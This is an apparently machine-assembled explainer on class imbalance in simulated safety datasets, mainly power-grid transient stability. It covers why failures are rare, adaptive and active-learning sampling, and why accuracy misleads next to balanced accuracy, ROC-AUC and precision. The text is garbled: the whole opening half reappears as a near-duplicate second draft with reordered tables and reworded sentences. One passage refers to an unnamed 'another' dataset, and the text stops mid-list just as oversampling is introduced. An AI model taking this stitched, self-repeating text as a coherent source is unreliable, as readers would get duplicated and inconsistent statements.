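# Random oversampling and cross-validation for rare-failure classifiers, and how they distort accuracy estimates

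## Why are failures rare in simulated safety data, and why does accuracy then mislead?

Random oversampling and k-fold cross-validation are both routine in machine learning. Random oversampling copies randomly drawn rows of a rare class until that class makes up a chosen share of the training data, often half. People use k-fold cross-validation to estimate how well a model will do on new data and to choose between models. It splits the data into k parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used once for testing.

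Random oversampling and cross-validation are often used together in safety work, because simulators there tend to produce thousands of safe runs and only a few failures. If the two are applied in the wrong order, or the classifier is scored on the wrong mix of cases, a useless classifier can look nearly perfect. Understanding how this happens requires knowing why failures are rare and what accuracy, the usual score, measures when they are.

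### Predicting which runs will fail

A simulator takes a description of a scenario, such as the load on a power grid or the starting position of a car, and computes what happens next. An engineer runs it many times with different inputs and labels each run safe or failed. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the inputs alone.

The advantage of a classifier over a detailed simulation is speed. Simulating a large grid in detail takes too long to guide an operator in the moments after a fault, while the grid classifier that Chen, Han and colleagues built in *A Data Segmentation-Based Ensemble Classification Method* (2019) needs about 0.06 milliseconds per case.

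Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) define the task in *How to Learn a Model Checker*. (Model checking is a branch of formal verification; one of its standard questions is whether a system can reach a forbidden state.) Given a simulated system, a set U of unsafe states and a time bound T, a starting state s is labelled positive if the simulation from s enters U at any time up to T, and negative otherwise. The classifier is a function from starting states to labels, learned from a finite set of labelled examples. Failures are therefore the positive class, and their share of a dataset is their prevalence.

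Power grids make a good worked case, since many groups have published simulated datasets on their transient stability. Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, define a stable power system as one that can regain an operating equilibrium after a physical disturbance, with practically the whole system intact. Transient stability is the part of this that concerns large disturbances and synchronous generators, the heavy rotating machines that all have to turn in step with one another. A turbine pushes each rotor forward and the electrical load holds it back. A short circuit nearby upsets the balance: the generator can no longer deliver its power, the turbine goes on pushing, and the rotor speeds up. In its simplest form, as Suprême, de Montigny and Zinflou (2026), in *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment*,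 write it, the motion of one generator obeys

(2H/ωₛ) · dω/dt + D·ω = Pₘ − Pₑ

where ω is the rotor's deviation from normal speed, ωₛ that normal speed, H the machine's inertia, D its damping, Pₘ the mechanical power going in and Pₑ the electrical power coming out. If protective equipment clears the fault quickly, the rotor swings back into step. If the fault lasts too long, the rotor slips away from the others and the grid has lost synchronism. The longest fault that the grid survives is its critical clearing time.

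The label comes from the rotor angles. Chen and colleagues call a run unstable if any generator's angle exceeds 360° at the end of the simulation. In their example, a standard test grid with 39 buses (nodes where lines, generators or loads connect) remains stable after a 0.1-second fault but loses synchronism if the same fault lasts 0.26 seconds. Suprême and colleagues set the limit at 180° of separation between machines. Using the 360° rule instead would relabel only 30 of their 20,000 runs, because almost no run ends between the two limits.

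Chen and colleagues built their main dataset from a 140-bus model of the grid in the northeastern United States. For each run, they varied generator output and load at random within 20% of a base case, short-circuited a randomly chosen line for 0.12 seconds, simulated the response and labeled it stable or unstable. Of 16,000 runs, 2,761 (17%) were unstable, which is a high share for safety data.

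### Why so few runs fail

Engineers design power grids to remain stable after faults. NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, requires planners under its standard *TPL-001-5.1* to assess their systems against listed categories of contingency, such as the loss of a line or a generator. The table of planning events in the standard's predecessor, *TPL-001-4* (2017), begins with the requirement that "The System shall remain stable." Most simulated faults on a grid that meets such a rule will therefore leave it stable. *Improving the Performance of Transient Stability Prediction using Resampling Methods* (2019) and *Contingency-based adaptive synthetic data generation to improve transient stability prediction* (2021) both attribute the imbalance in grid training data to this design for stability. The 2021 paper adds that classifiers trained on such data get unstable cases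 wrong more often than stable ones.

Failures become rare as an agent trains. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) worked with agents that learn by trial and error to park a car, make a simulated humanoid walk, or drive round a track. Each training episode starts from a different configuration of the environment and ends in success or failure, so the training log is also a labelled dataset. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on that log and uses it to search for configurations in which the trained agent will fail.

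An untrained agent acts at random and often fails whatever the configuration, so the early failures in the log are plentiful but almost useless for predicting when the finished agent will fail. Late failures are informative but scarce. When Biagiola and Tonella dropped the first 30% of the data, the parking agent had 206 failures left from a log of 8,789 episodes (about 3% of the remaining episodes), the humanoid had 270 from 6,965 (about 6%) and the driving agent had 194 from 11,274 (about 2%). When they trained more robust agents in easier environments, they had only 17 failures for parking and 13 for driving. They then replaced the classifier with a model that predicts a continuous quantity, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track, so that they could also use near misses.

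Simulations of mature driving software may produce no failures at all. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner, or path-choosing component, of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of random simulations. The commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000 simulations, which took 26 hours to run. Oversampling cannot help with such data because there are no failure rows to copy.

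Some of the scarcity comes from how runs are labeled and divided. Under the definition that Phan and colleagues use, a run that turns unsafe within 5 seconds also counts as unsafe within 10, but not necessarily the reverse, so shortening the time bound can remove failures but never add them. Cutting runs into short segments lowers the share of failures further. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) uses a sliding window to turn 8,000 simulated grid trajectories into about 18 million training samples, more than 2,000 per run. Those samples are used to forecast the next time step and have no safe-or-failed label, but the same arithmetic applies to segments that do. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, each run has 100 segments, and only the segment in which the failure happens is labeled a failure, the share of failures drops from 5% to 0.05%, even though the number of failed runs is unchanged.

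### The failure share is partly a choice

The share of failures in a simulated dataset is usually not an estimate of how often the system fails, because someone chose the inputs.

The dataset of Suprême and colleagues shows how much that choice affects the share of failures. They simulated 20,000 faults on a small 9-bus grid, and 51% of the runs were unstable. They attribute the near-even split to the wide ranges over which they varied load and generation across many fault locations. They also drew fault durations evenly from 0.08 to 0.45 seconds. No run with a fault shorter than about 0.18 seconds became unstable, and none with a fault longer than about 0.35 seconds stayed stable. Each of those zones covers about 27% of the range. A different range of durations could therefore have produced a dataset with no failures or one with only failures. The unstable share also varied by fault location,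 from 27% at one site to 73% at another.

Other groups have set the share of unstable runs directly. *A Predictive Online Transient Stability Assessment with Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) uses 5,000 stable and 5,000 unstable simulations to keep imbalance from harming accuracy. *Learning to Test* (2026) instead starts with a 39-bus benchmark in which 42% of runs are unstable and draws a training set of 5,000 runs, of which only 250 (5%) are unstable. In *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* (2022), one simulation method yields four quite different shares, depending on the grid and on whether the simulated disturbance hits one node or several.

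| Dataset | Grid and design | Runs | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suprême and colleagues | 9-bus, faults of 0.08–0.45 s | 20,000 | 10,208 | 51% |
| *A Predictive Online Transient Stability Assessment with Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Networks* | 118-bus, share fixed in advance | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| *Learning to Test* | 39-bus, before resampling | 12,852 | 5,392 | 42% |
| *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* | 39-bus, several nodes disturbed | 60,000 | 16,112 | 27% |
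| Chen and colleagues | 140-bus, faults of 0.12 s | 16,000 | 2,761 | 17% |
| *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* | 39-bus, one node disturbed | 39,000 | 3,651 | 9% |
| *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* | 118-bus, several nodes disturbed | 12,000 | 868 | 7% |
| *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* | 118-bus, one node disturbed | 52,038 | 1,284 | 2.5% |

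A little notation makes the point precise. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework*, write the probability of instability as

P = ∫_F f(x) dx

where F is the set of inputs for which the grid fails and f(x) is the density with which those inputs occur. A dataset whose inputs come from some other density q(x) has an expected failure share of ∫_F q(x) dx. The region F is the same in both integrals and belongs to the grid. The density q belongs to whoever set up the simulation, and unless q resembles f, the two numbers have no particular relation. Liu and colleagues note that earlier probabilistic studies typically worked where instability had a probability of 10% to 30%, while in practice it is often far rarer; their own target is events below 1%.

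Safe cases can also be the rare class. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* that recorded operating points of real grids are mostly stable, whereas the space of possible inputs is mostly insecure, because most combinations of generation, voltage and load violate some limit. A historical dataset therefore contains few failures, while one that samples the input space evenly can contain few safe cases. The balance also varies in simulated tests of self-driving cars. For SDC-Scissor, a tool that selects such tests, the share of unsafe tests ranged from 26% to 96% depending on the car's driving style.

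### Simulating more failures instead of copying them

A team with too few failures can generate more by running more simulations, an option that a hospital with too few patients doesn't have.

To build the training set, Phan and colleagues draw starting states evenly from the whole state space and simulate each one. Whenever a state leads to a failure, they draw n more states from a small region around it and simulate those too. They choose n for each application so that the training set has comparable numbers of failures and safe cases. For the test set, they draw states evenly without the extra sampling, so the proportion of failures is not adjusted.

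One of their systems is an inverted pendulum on a cart, which fails if it tips more than 45° from upright. Adaptive sampling gave training sets with 35% and 41% failures, while the evenly drawn test set had 12.5%. For a model of a spiking neuron, even sampling produced about 54% failures, so they left the training set unchanged. For the quadcopter, the adaptively sampled training sets had a lower share of failures (about 47%) than the test set (72%), and it is not obvious how a procedure that adds states only around failures would lower that share.

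Each additional state requires a simulation, while copying a row does not. But each is a new case with a label that the simulator has computed, whereas a copied row repeats a location the classifier already has. Some neighbours of a failing state are safe, and those are especially useful because they show where the boundary between safe and failed runs lies. Phan and colleagues also deliberately skew the training data but not the test data, which matters just as much. They describe the even test sample as giving an unbiased evaluation, which is right as long as the question concerns all starting states equally, but a real pendulum under control would spend most of its time near upright.

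When failures are rarer still, waiting for an even sample to hit one is wasteful. Liu and colleagues reckon that at a failure probability of about 1%, brute force takes around 100,000 simulations to collect 1,000 unstable cases. Their alternative is active learning, in which a provisional model decides what to simulate next. They start with about 50 simulated cases and fit a Kriging model, a statistical interpolator that gives for any input x both a predicted stability margin μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The margin is the critical clearing time minus the actual duration of the fault, so a negative margin means instability. The procedure then goes as follows:

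1. Predict the margin for a pool of 100,000 unsimulated inputs, and take the share with a negative prediction as the estimated failure probability.
2. Compute U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x) for every input in the pool. A small U means that the prediction lies close to the boundary, or is very uncertain, or both.
3. Simulate the ten inputs with the smallest U, add them to the training data and refit the model.
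4. Stop when the estimated probability has varied by no more than 2% over five rounds, or after 390 added cases.

This works even if the first 50 cases contain no failure, because a margin of 0.02 seconds contains information that the label "stable" omits. Liu and colleagues distinguish their method from the usual remedies for imbalance, which start from a labelled dataset and typically assume that it already holds hundreds of unstable cases. In their tests, the method used a few hundred well-chosen simulations and outperformed neural networks trained on ten times as many. Giraud and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the boundary when a decision tree trained on samples close to it also classified distant points accurately.

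Searching for failures produces data that no longer resembles what would occur without the search. Warner and colleagues applied two search methods to the truck planner that had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversarial agent to choose the sensor noise, and it produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, produced them in 3.1% of 300. The stress-testing collisions tended to share a single pattern, while the diffusion method found a more varied set that was also more likely to arise by chance. Both methods are good sources of training examples, but neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash, and a test set built from either method's runs would misrepresent that rate too.

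### A running example: 1,000 runs, 50 failures

Suppose an engineer has simulated 1,000 runs and 50 of them failed, a prevalence of 5%, the same as in the training set of *Learning to Test*. A classifier gives each run a score, and the engineer sets a decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a run as a failure. At this threshold, it flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 safe runs. A confusion matrix shows the four possible outcomes.

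| | Flagged as failure | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really failed | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Really safe | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The usual scores are all computed from these cells. The last column of the next table gives these scores for a classifier that always predicts "safe".

| Score | Definition | This classifier | Always "safe" |
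|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all runs classified correctly | 895/1,000 = 89.5% | 95% |
| Recall | share of true failures flagged | 40/50 = 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | share of safe runs wrongly flagged | 95/950 = 10% | 0% |
| Precision | share of flagged runs that are true failures | 40/135 = 29.6% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on failures and on safe runs | (80% + 90%)/2 = 85% | 50% |
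| ROC-AUC | chance that a random failure outscores a random safe run | 0.85 from yes-or-no answers | 0.5 |

By accuracy, the classifier that finds four failures in five loses to the one that finds none. The reason is visible once accuracy is split by class. With prevalence p,

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

At p = 0.05, catching every failure instead of none raises accuracy by five percentage points, and increasing the false positive rate from zero to a little over 5% cancels that gain. Ranking classifiers by accuracy on these data therefore compares almost entirely how they classify safe runs.

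The same weighting affects training. Chen and colleagues write the error that a standard learning algorithm minimises as the sum of the error rates on stable and unstable cases, each multiplied by that class's share of the data. When stable cases dominate, the easiest way to lower the total is to move the decision boundary into the unstable region. They demonstrated this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on two features from the 39-bus grid, keeping 100 unstable cases and raising the number of stable ones from 100 to 1,000. With equal numbers, the classifier recognised 74% of the stable cases and 75% of the unstable ones. At ten to one, it recognised 98.4% of the stable cases and 33% of the unstable ones. If the scored cases have the same mix as the training data, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 92.5% while recall on unstable cases fell by more than half. The final accuracy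 is less than two points above the 90.9% that a classifier would get by always answering "stable".

Balanced accuracy corrects this by giving each class half the weight, whatever its size. The always-safe classifier gets 50%, and so does a coin toss. ROC-AUC also avoids depending on a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It also equals the fraction of pairs of one failure and one safe run in which the failure has the higher score, with ties counting half. The running example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, the failure would score higher in the 40 × 855 = 34,200 pairs where the classifier flags it and passes the safe run, tie in 12,350 and score lower in 950. ROC-AUC would then be 0.85, the same as the balanced accuracy.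 Graded scores break those ties, so ROC-AUC could be anywhere between 0.72 and 0.98, depending on how well they rank the runs on each side of the threshold.

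## Why are failures rare in simulated safety data, and why does accuracy then mislead?

When a dataset has few examples of one class, random oversampling copies randomly drawn rows of that class until the class makes up a chosen share of the training data, often half. People use k-fold cross-validation to estimate how well a model will do on new data and to choose between models. It splits the data into k parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

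Random oversampling and cross-validation are often used together in safety work, because simulators tend to produce thousands of runs that end safely and only a few that end badly. Applying them in the wrong order, or scoring on the wrong mix of cases, can make a useless classifier look nearly perfect. Understanding how requires knowing why failures are scarce and what accuracy, the usual score, measures when they are.

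### Predicting which runs will fail

A simulator takes inputs that describe a scenario, such as the load on a power grid or the starting position of a car, and computes what happens next. An engineer runs it many times with different inputs and labels each run safe or failed. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, then learns to predict the label from the inputs alone.

A classifier is faster than a detailed simulation, which for a large grid takes too long to guide an operator in the moments after a fault. The grid classifier in *A Data Segmentation-Based Ensemble Classification Method* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2019) needs about 0.06 milliseconds per case.

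*How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) defines the task for a simulated system with a set U of unsafe states and a time bound T. (Model checking is a branch of formal verification, often used to check whether a system can reach a forbidden state.) A starting state s is labelled positive if the simulation from s enters U at any time up to T, and negative otherwise. The classifier maps starting states to labels and learns from a finite set of labelled examples. Failures are therefore the positive class, and their share of a dataset is called the prevalence.

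Power grids make a good worked case, since many groups have published simulated datasets on their transient stability. Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, define stability as the ability of a power system to regain an operating equilibrium after a physical disturbance, with practically the whole system intact. Transient stability is the part of this that concerns large disturbances and synchronous generators, the heavy rotating machines that all have to turn in step with one another. A turbine pushes each rotor forward and the electrical load holds it back. A short circuit nearby upsets the balance: the generator can no longer deliver its power, the turbine goes on pushing, and the rotor speeds up. In its simplest form, as Suprême, de Montigny and Zinflou (2026), in *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability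 Assessment*, write it, the motion of one generator obeys

(2H/ωₛ) · dω/dt + D·ω = Pₘ − Pₑ

where ω is the rotor's deviation from normal speed, ωₛ that normal speed, H the machine's inertia, D its damping, Pₘ the mechanical power going in and Pₑ the electrical power coming out. If protective equipment clears the fault quickly, the rotor swings back into step. If the fault lasts too long, the rotor slips away from the others and the grid loses synchronism. The longest fault that the grid survives is its critical clearing time.

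Each simulated run is labelled stable or unstable according to the generators' rotor angles. Chen and colleagues call a run unstable if any generator's angle exceeds 360° at the end of the simulation. In their example, a standard test grid with 39 buses (nodes where lines, generators or loads connect) stays stable after a 0.1-second fault but loses synchronism if the same fault lasts 0.26 seconds. Suprême and colleagues set the limit at 180° of separation between machines. The choice hardly matters, since a 360° limit would relabel only 30 of their 20,000 runs.

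Chen and colleagues built their main dataset by simulating faults on a 140-bus model of the grid in the northeastern United States. In each run, they varied generator output and load at random within 20% of a base case, short-circuited a randomly chosen line for 0.12 seconds, and labelled the simulated response stable or unstable. Of 16,000 runs, 2,761 (17%) were unstable, which is a high proportion for safety data.

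### Why so few runs fail

Failures are rare in simulated grid data because engineers design grids to withstand faults. Under *TPL-001-5.1*, a planning standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, planners must assess their systems against listed categories of contingency, such as the loss of a line or a generator. The table of planning events in its predecessor, *Standard TPL-001-4* (2017), begins with the requirement "The System shall remain stable." Most simulated faults on a grid that meets such a rule will leave it stable, so stable cases outnumber unstable ones in the training data. *Improving the Performance of Transient Stability Prediction using Resampling Methods* (2019) and *Contingency-based adaptive synthetic data generation to improve transient stability prediction* (2021) both attribute this imbalance to how grids are designed, and the 2021 paper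 adds that it leads classifiers to mispredict the unstable cases in particular.

Failures become rare as an agent trains. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested agents that learn by trial and error to park a car, make a simulated humanoid walk, or drive along a track. Each training episode starts from a different configuration of the environment and ends in success or failure, so the training log serves as a labelled dataset. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on that log and uses it to search for configurations in which the trained agent will fail.

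An untrained agent acts at random and often fails whatever the configuration, so the many failures early in the training log are nearly useless for predicting when the finished agent will fail. Later failures are informative but scarce. After Biagiola and Tonella dropped the first 30% of the data, the parking agent had 206 failures left from a log of 8,789 episodes, the humanoid 270 from 6,965 and the driving agent 194 from 11,274, or roughly 3%, 6% and 2% of the remaining episodes. When they trained more robust agents in easier environments, two of the three tasks had very few failures, with 17 for parking and 13 for driving. With so few failures, they replaced the classifier with a model that predicts a continuous quantity, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track, so that it could also learn from near misses.

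Simulations of mature driving software may contain no failures at all. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, the component that chooses its path. In the simulations, another vehicle cuts in ahead while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple textbook model of a driver crashed in 40.1% of random simulations. The commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000, which took 26 hours to run. Oversampling cannot help here because there are no failure rows to copy.

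Failures are rare partly because of how runs are labeled and split. Under the definition that Phan and colleagues use, a run that turns unsafe within 5 seconds also counts as unsafe within 10, so shortening the time bound can remove failures but never add them. Cutting runs into short segments lowers the share of failures further. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) uses a sliding window to turn 8,000 simulated grid trajectories into about 18 million training samples, more than 2,000 per run. Those samples are used to forecast the next time step and have no safe-or-failed label, but splitting runs multiplies labeled samples in the same way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, each run is cut into 100 segments, and only the segment in which the failure happens is labeled a failure. The share of failures drops from 5% of runs to 0.05% of segments, although the number of failed runs is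 unchanged.

### The failure share is partly a choice

The share of failures in a simulated dataset is usually not an estimate of how often the system fails, because people chose which inputs to simulate.

The dataset of Suprême and colleagues shows how much the share of failures depends on that choice. They simulated 20,000 faults on a small 9-bus grid, and 51% of the runs were unstable. They attribute this near-even split to the wide ranges over which they varied load and generation across many fault locations. The range of fault durations, which they drew evenly from 0.08 to 0.45 seconds, also mattered. Every run with a fault shorter than about 0.18 seconds stayed stable, and every run with a fault longer than about 0.35 seconds became unstable. Each of those zones covers about 27% of the range. A range that ended at 0.18 seconds would have produced no failures, and one that began at 0.35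 seconds would have produced only failures. The unstable share also varied with the location of the fault, from 27% at one site to 73% at another.

Other groups have set the share of unstable runs directly. *A Predictive Online Transient Stability Assessment with Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) uses 5,000 stable and 5,000 unstable simulations to avoid the loss of accuracy that imbalance causes. *Learning to Test* (2026) instead makes unstable runs rarer. It starts with a 39-bus benchmark in which 42% of runs are unstable and draws a training set of 5,000 runs, of which only 250 (5%) are unstable. In *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* (2022), one simulation method produces four quite different shares, depending on the grid and on whether the simulated disturbance affects one node or several.

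| Grid and design | Runs | Unstable | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, faults of 0.08–0.45 s | 20,000 | 10,208 | 51% | Suprême and colleagues |
| 118-bus, share fixed in advance | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | *A Predictive Online Transient Stability Assessment with Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Networks* |
| 39-bus, before resampling | 12,852 | 5,392 | 42% | *Learning to Test* |
| 140-bus, faults of 0.12 s | 16,000 | 2,761 | 17% | Chen and colleagues |
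| 39-bus, several nodes disturbed | 60,000 | 16,112 | 27% | *Fast Transient Stability Prediction Using Grid-informed Temporal and Topological Embedding* |
| 39-bus, one node disturbed | 39,000 | 3,651 | 9% | same paper |
| 118-bus, several nodes disturbed | 12,000 | 868 | 7% | same paper |
| 118-bus, one node disturbed | 52,038 | 1,284 | 2.5% | same paper |

A little notation makes the point precise. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework*, write the probability of instability as

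P = ∫_F f(x) dx

where F is the set of inputs for which the grid fails and f(x) is the density with which those inputs occur. A dataset whose inputs come from some other density q(x) has an expected failure share of ∫_F q(x) dx. The region F is the same in both integrals and depends on the grid. The density q depends on whoever set up the simulation, and unless q resembles f, the two numbers have no particular relation. Liu and colleagues note that earlier probabilistic studies typically worked where instability had a probability of 10% to 30%, while in practice it is often far rarer; their own target is events below 1%.

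Failures can also be the majority. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, point out that recorded operating points of real grids are mostly stable, whereas the space of possible inputs is mostly insecure because much of it violates some physical or operating limit. Historical datasets therefore contain few failures, while datasets that sample the input space evenly can contain few safe cases. Unstable cases are the majority in another simulated grid dataset that researchers often use to train classifiers. For SDC-Scissor, a tool that selects simulated tests for self-driving cars, the share of unsafe tests ranged from 26% to 96% depending on the car's driving style.

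### Simulating more failures instead of copying them

Unlike a team working from a fixed set of records, a team that still has the simulator can run it again when failures are too few.

For the training set, Phan and colleagues draw starting states evenly from the whole state space and simulate each one. Whenever a state turns out to be a failure, they draw n more states from a small region around it and simulate those too. They choose n for each application so that the training set has comparable numbers of failures and safe cases. For the test set, they draw states evenly without the extra sampling around failures, and they don't adjust the balance.

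One of their systems is an inverted pendulum on a cart, which fails if it tips more than 45° from upright. Its evenly sampled test set had 12.5% failures, while adaptive sampling gave training sets with 35% and 41%. For a model of a spiking neuron, even sampling already produced about 54% failures, so they did not adjust the training set. For the quadcopter, the adaptively sampled training sets had a lower share of failures than the test set, about 47% compared with 72%. It is not obvious how a procedure that adds states only around failures would lower their share.

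Each additional state requires a new simulation, which copying does not, but it adds a new case with a label computed by the simulator. A copied row only repeats a location already in the data. Some neighbours of a failing state are safe, and these are especially useful because they show where the boundary between safe and failed runs lies. Keeping training and test data separate matters just as much. Phan and colleagues deliberately skew the training data but not the test data. They describe the even test sample as giving an unbiased evaluation, which is right if all starting states count equally, but a real pendulum under control would presumably spend most of its time near upright.

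When failures are rarer still, waiting for an even sample to hit one is wasteful. Liu and colleagues reckon that at a failure probability of about 1%, brute force takes around 100,000 simulations to collect 1,000 unstable cases. Their alternative is active learning, in which a provisional model guides the choice of the next simulations. They start with about 50 simulated cases and fit a Kriging model, a statistical interpolator that gives for any input x both a predicted stability margin μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The margin is the critical clearing time minus the actual duration of the fault, so a negative margin means instability. The procedure then goes as follows:

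1. Predict the margin for a pool of 100,000 unsimulated inputs, and take the share with a negative prediction as the estimated failure probability.
2. Stop if that estimate has varied by no more than 2% over five rounds, or if the limit of 390 added cases is used up.
3. Otherwise compute U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x) for every input in the pool. A small U means that the prediction lies close to the boundary, or is very uncertain, or both.
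4. Simulate the ten inputs with the smallest U, add them to the training data, refit the model and return to the first step.

This works even if the first 50 cases contain no failure, because a margin of 0.02 seconds carries information that the label "stable" omits. Liu and colleagues distinguish their method from the usual remedies for imbalance, which start from a labelled dataset and typically assume that it already contains hundreds of unstable cases. In their tests, their method, using a few hundred well-chosen simulations, beat neural networks trained on ten times as many. Giraud and colleagues also found that samples near the boundary were the valuable ones, since a decision tree trained on them classified distant points accurately too.

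Searching for failures produces a sample unlike what would occur naturally. Warner and colleagues applied two search methods to the truck planner that had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversarial agent to choose the sensor noise, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, produced them in 3.1% of 300. Stress testing tends to find the same pattern repeatedly, while the diffusion method found more varied collisions that were also more likely to arise by chance. Both methods are good sources of training examples, but neither percentage is evidence of how often the truck would crash, and a test set built from either search would misrepresent that rate too.

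### A running example: 1,000 runs, 50 failures

Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. The prevalence of failures is 5%, the same as in the training set of *Learning to Test*. A classifier scores each run, and the engineer sets a decision threshold above which a run counts as a predicted failure. At this threshold, the classifier flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 safe runs. A confusion matrix shows the four possible outcomes.

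| | Flagged as failure | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really failed | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Really safe | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The usual scores are calculated from these cells. The last column of the next table gives the same scores for a classifier that always predicts "safe".

| Score | Definition | This classifier | Always "safe" |
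|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all runs classified correctly | 895/1,000 = 89.5% | 95% |
| Recall | share of true failures flagged | 40/50 = 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | share of safe runs wrongly flagged | 95/950 = 10% | 0% |
| Precision | share of flagged runs that are true failures | 40/135 = 29.6% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on failures and on safe runs | (80% + 90%)/2 = 85% | 50% |
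| ROC-AUC | chance that a random failure outscores a random safe run | 0.85 from yes-or-no answers | 0.5 |

By accuracy, the classifier that finds four failures in five loses to the one that finds none. The reason is visible once one splits accuracy by class. With prevalence p,

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

At p = 0.05, catching all failures instead of none raises accuracy by five percentage points. Raising the false positive rate from zero to a little over 5% lowers accuracy by the same amount. Ranking classifiers by accuracy on these data therefore mostly compares how well they classify safe runs.

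The same weighting affects training. A standard learning algorithm minimises an error that Chen and colleagues write as the error rate on stable cases times their share of the data, plus the error rate on unstable cases times theirs. When stable cases dominate, the easiest way to lower the total is to move the decision boundary into the unstable region. They demonstrated this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on two features from the 39-bus grid, keeping 100 unstable cases and raising the number of stable ones from 100 to 1,000. With equal numbers, the classifier recognised 74% of the stable cases and 75% of the unstable ones. At ten to one, it recognised 98.4% of the stable cases and 33% of the unstable ones. If the scored cases have the same mix as the training data, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 92.5% while recall of unstable cases fell by more than half. The final accuracy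 is less than two points above the 90.9% that a classifier would get by labelling every case stable.

Balanced accuracy fixes this by giving each class half the weight. The always-safe classifier gets 50%, about the same as a coin toss. ROC-AUC also weights the classes equally, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It also equals the fraction of pairs of one failure and one safe run in which the failure has the higher score, with ties counting half. The running example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, it would rank 40 × 855 = 34,200 pairs correctly by flagging the failure and passing the safe run, tie on 12,350 and rank 950 wrongly. That gives 0.85, the same as its balanced accuracy. Graded scores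 break the ties, so the result could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how well they rank the runs on each side of the threshold.

Precision combines counts from both classes, so it changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. With the same recall of 80% and false positive rate of 10%, a test set of 500 failures and 500 safe runs produces 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, which raises precision from 30% to 89%. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) also depends on prevalence. Random scores give a PR-AUC of about 0.05 on the running example and about 0.5 on the balanced set.

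Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what the classifier is for. The best parking classifier that Biagiola and Tonella trained had a precision of 24% and a recall of 17% on held-out data, so about three in four of its alarms were false and it missed about five in six failures. They prioritized precision because the classifier only had to steer a search towards promising configurations, where missing some failures is acceptable. For a monitor that warns of danger while a system is running, Phan and colleagues argue instead that missed failures are the errors to avoid.

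Phan and colleagues define the false negative rate as the number of missed failures divided by all test cases, while the more common definition divides by the failures alone. One of their decision trees for the pendulum has a false negative rate of 0.23% on 10,000 test cases, which means it missed 23 of the 1,250 failures, or 1.8%. By the same formula, the classifier that always predicts "safe" in the running example has a false negative rate of 5%, even though it misses every failure.

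## What does random oversampling do to a classifier, and does it help?

A standard learning algorithm trained on the running example's 950 safe runs and 50 failures will mostly fit the safe runs. Random oversampling changes the data and leaves the algorithm alone. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, use it to make the two classes equal in size. On the running example, that works like this:

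1. Subtract 50 from 950 to get the number of failure rows to add, which is 900.
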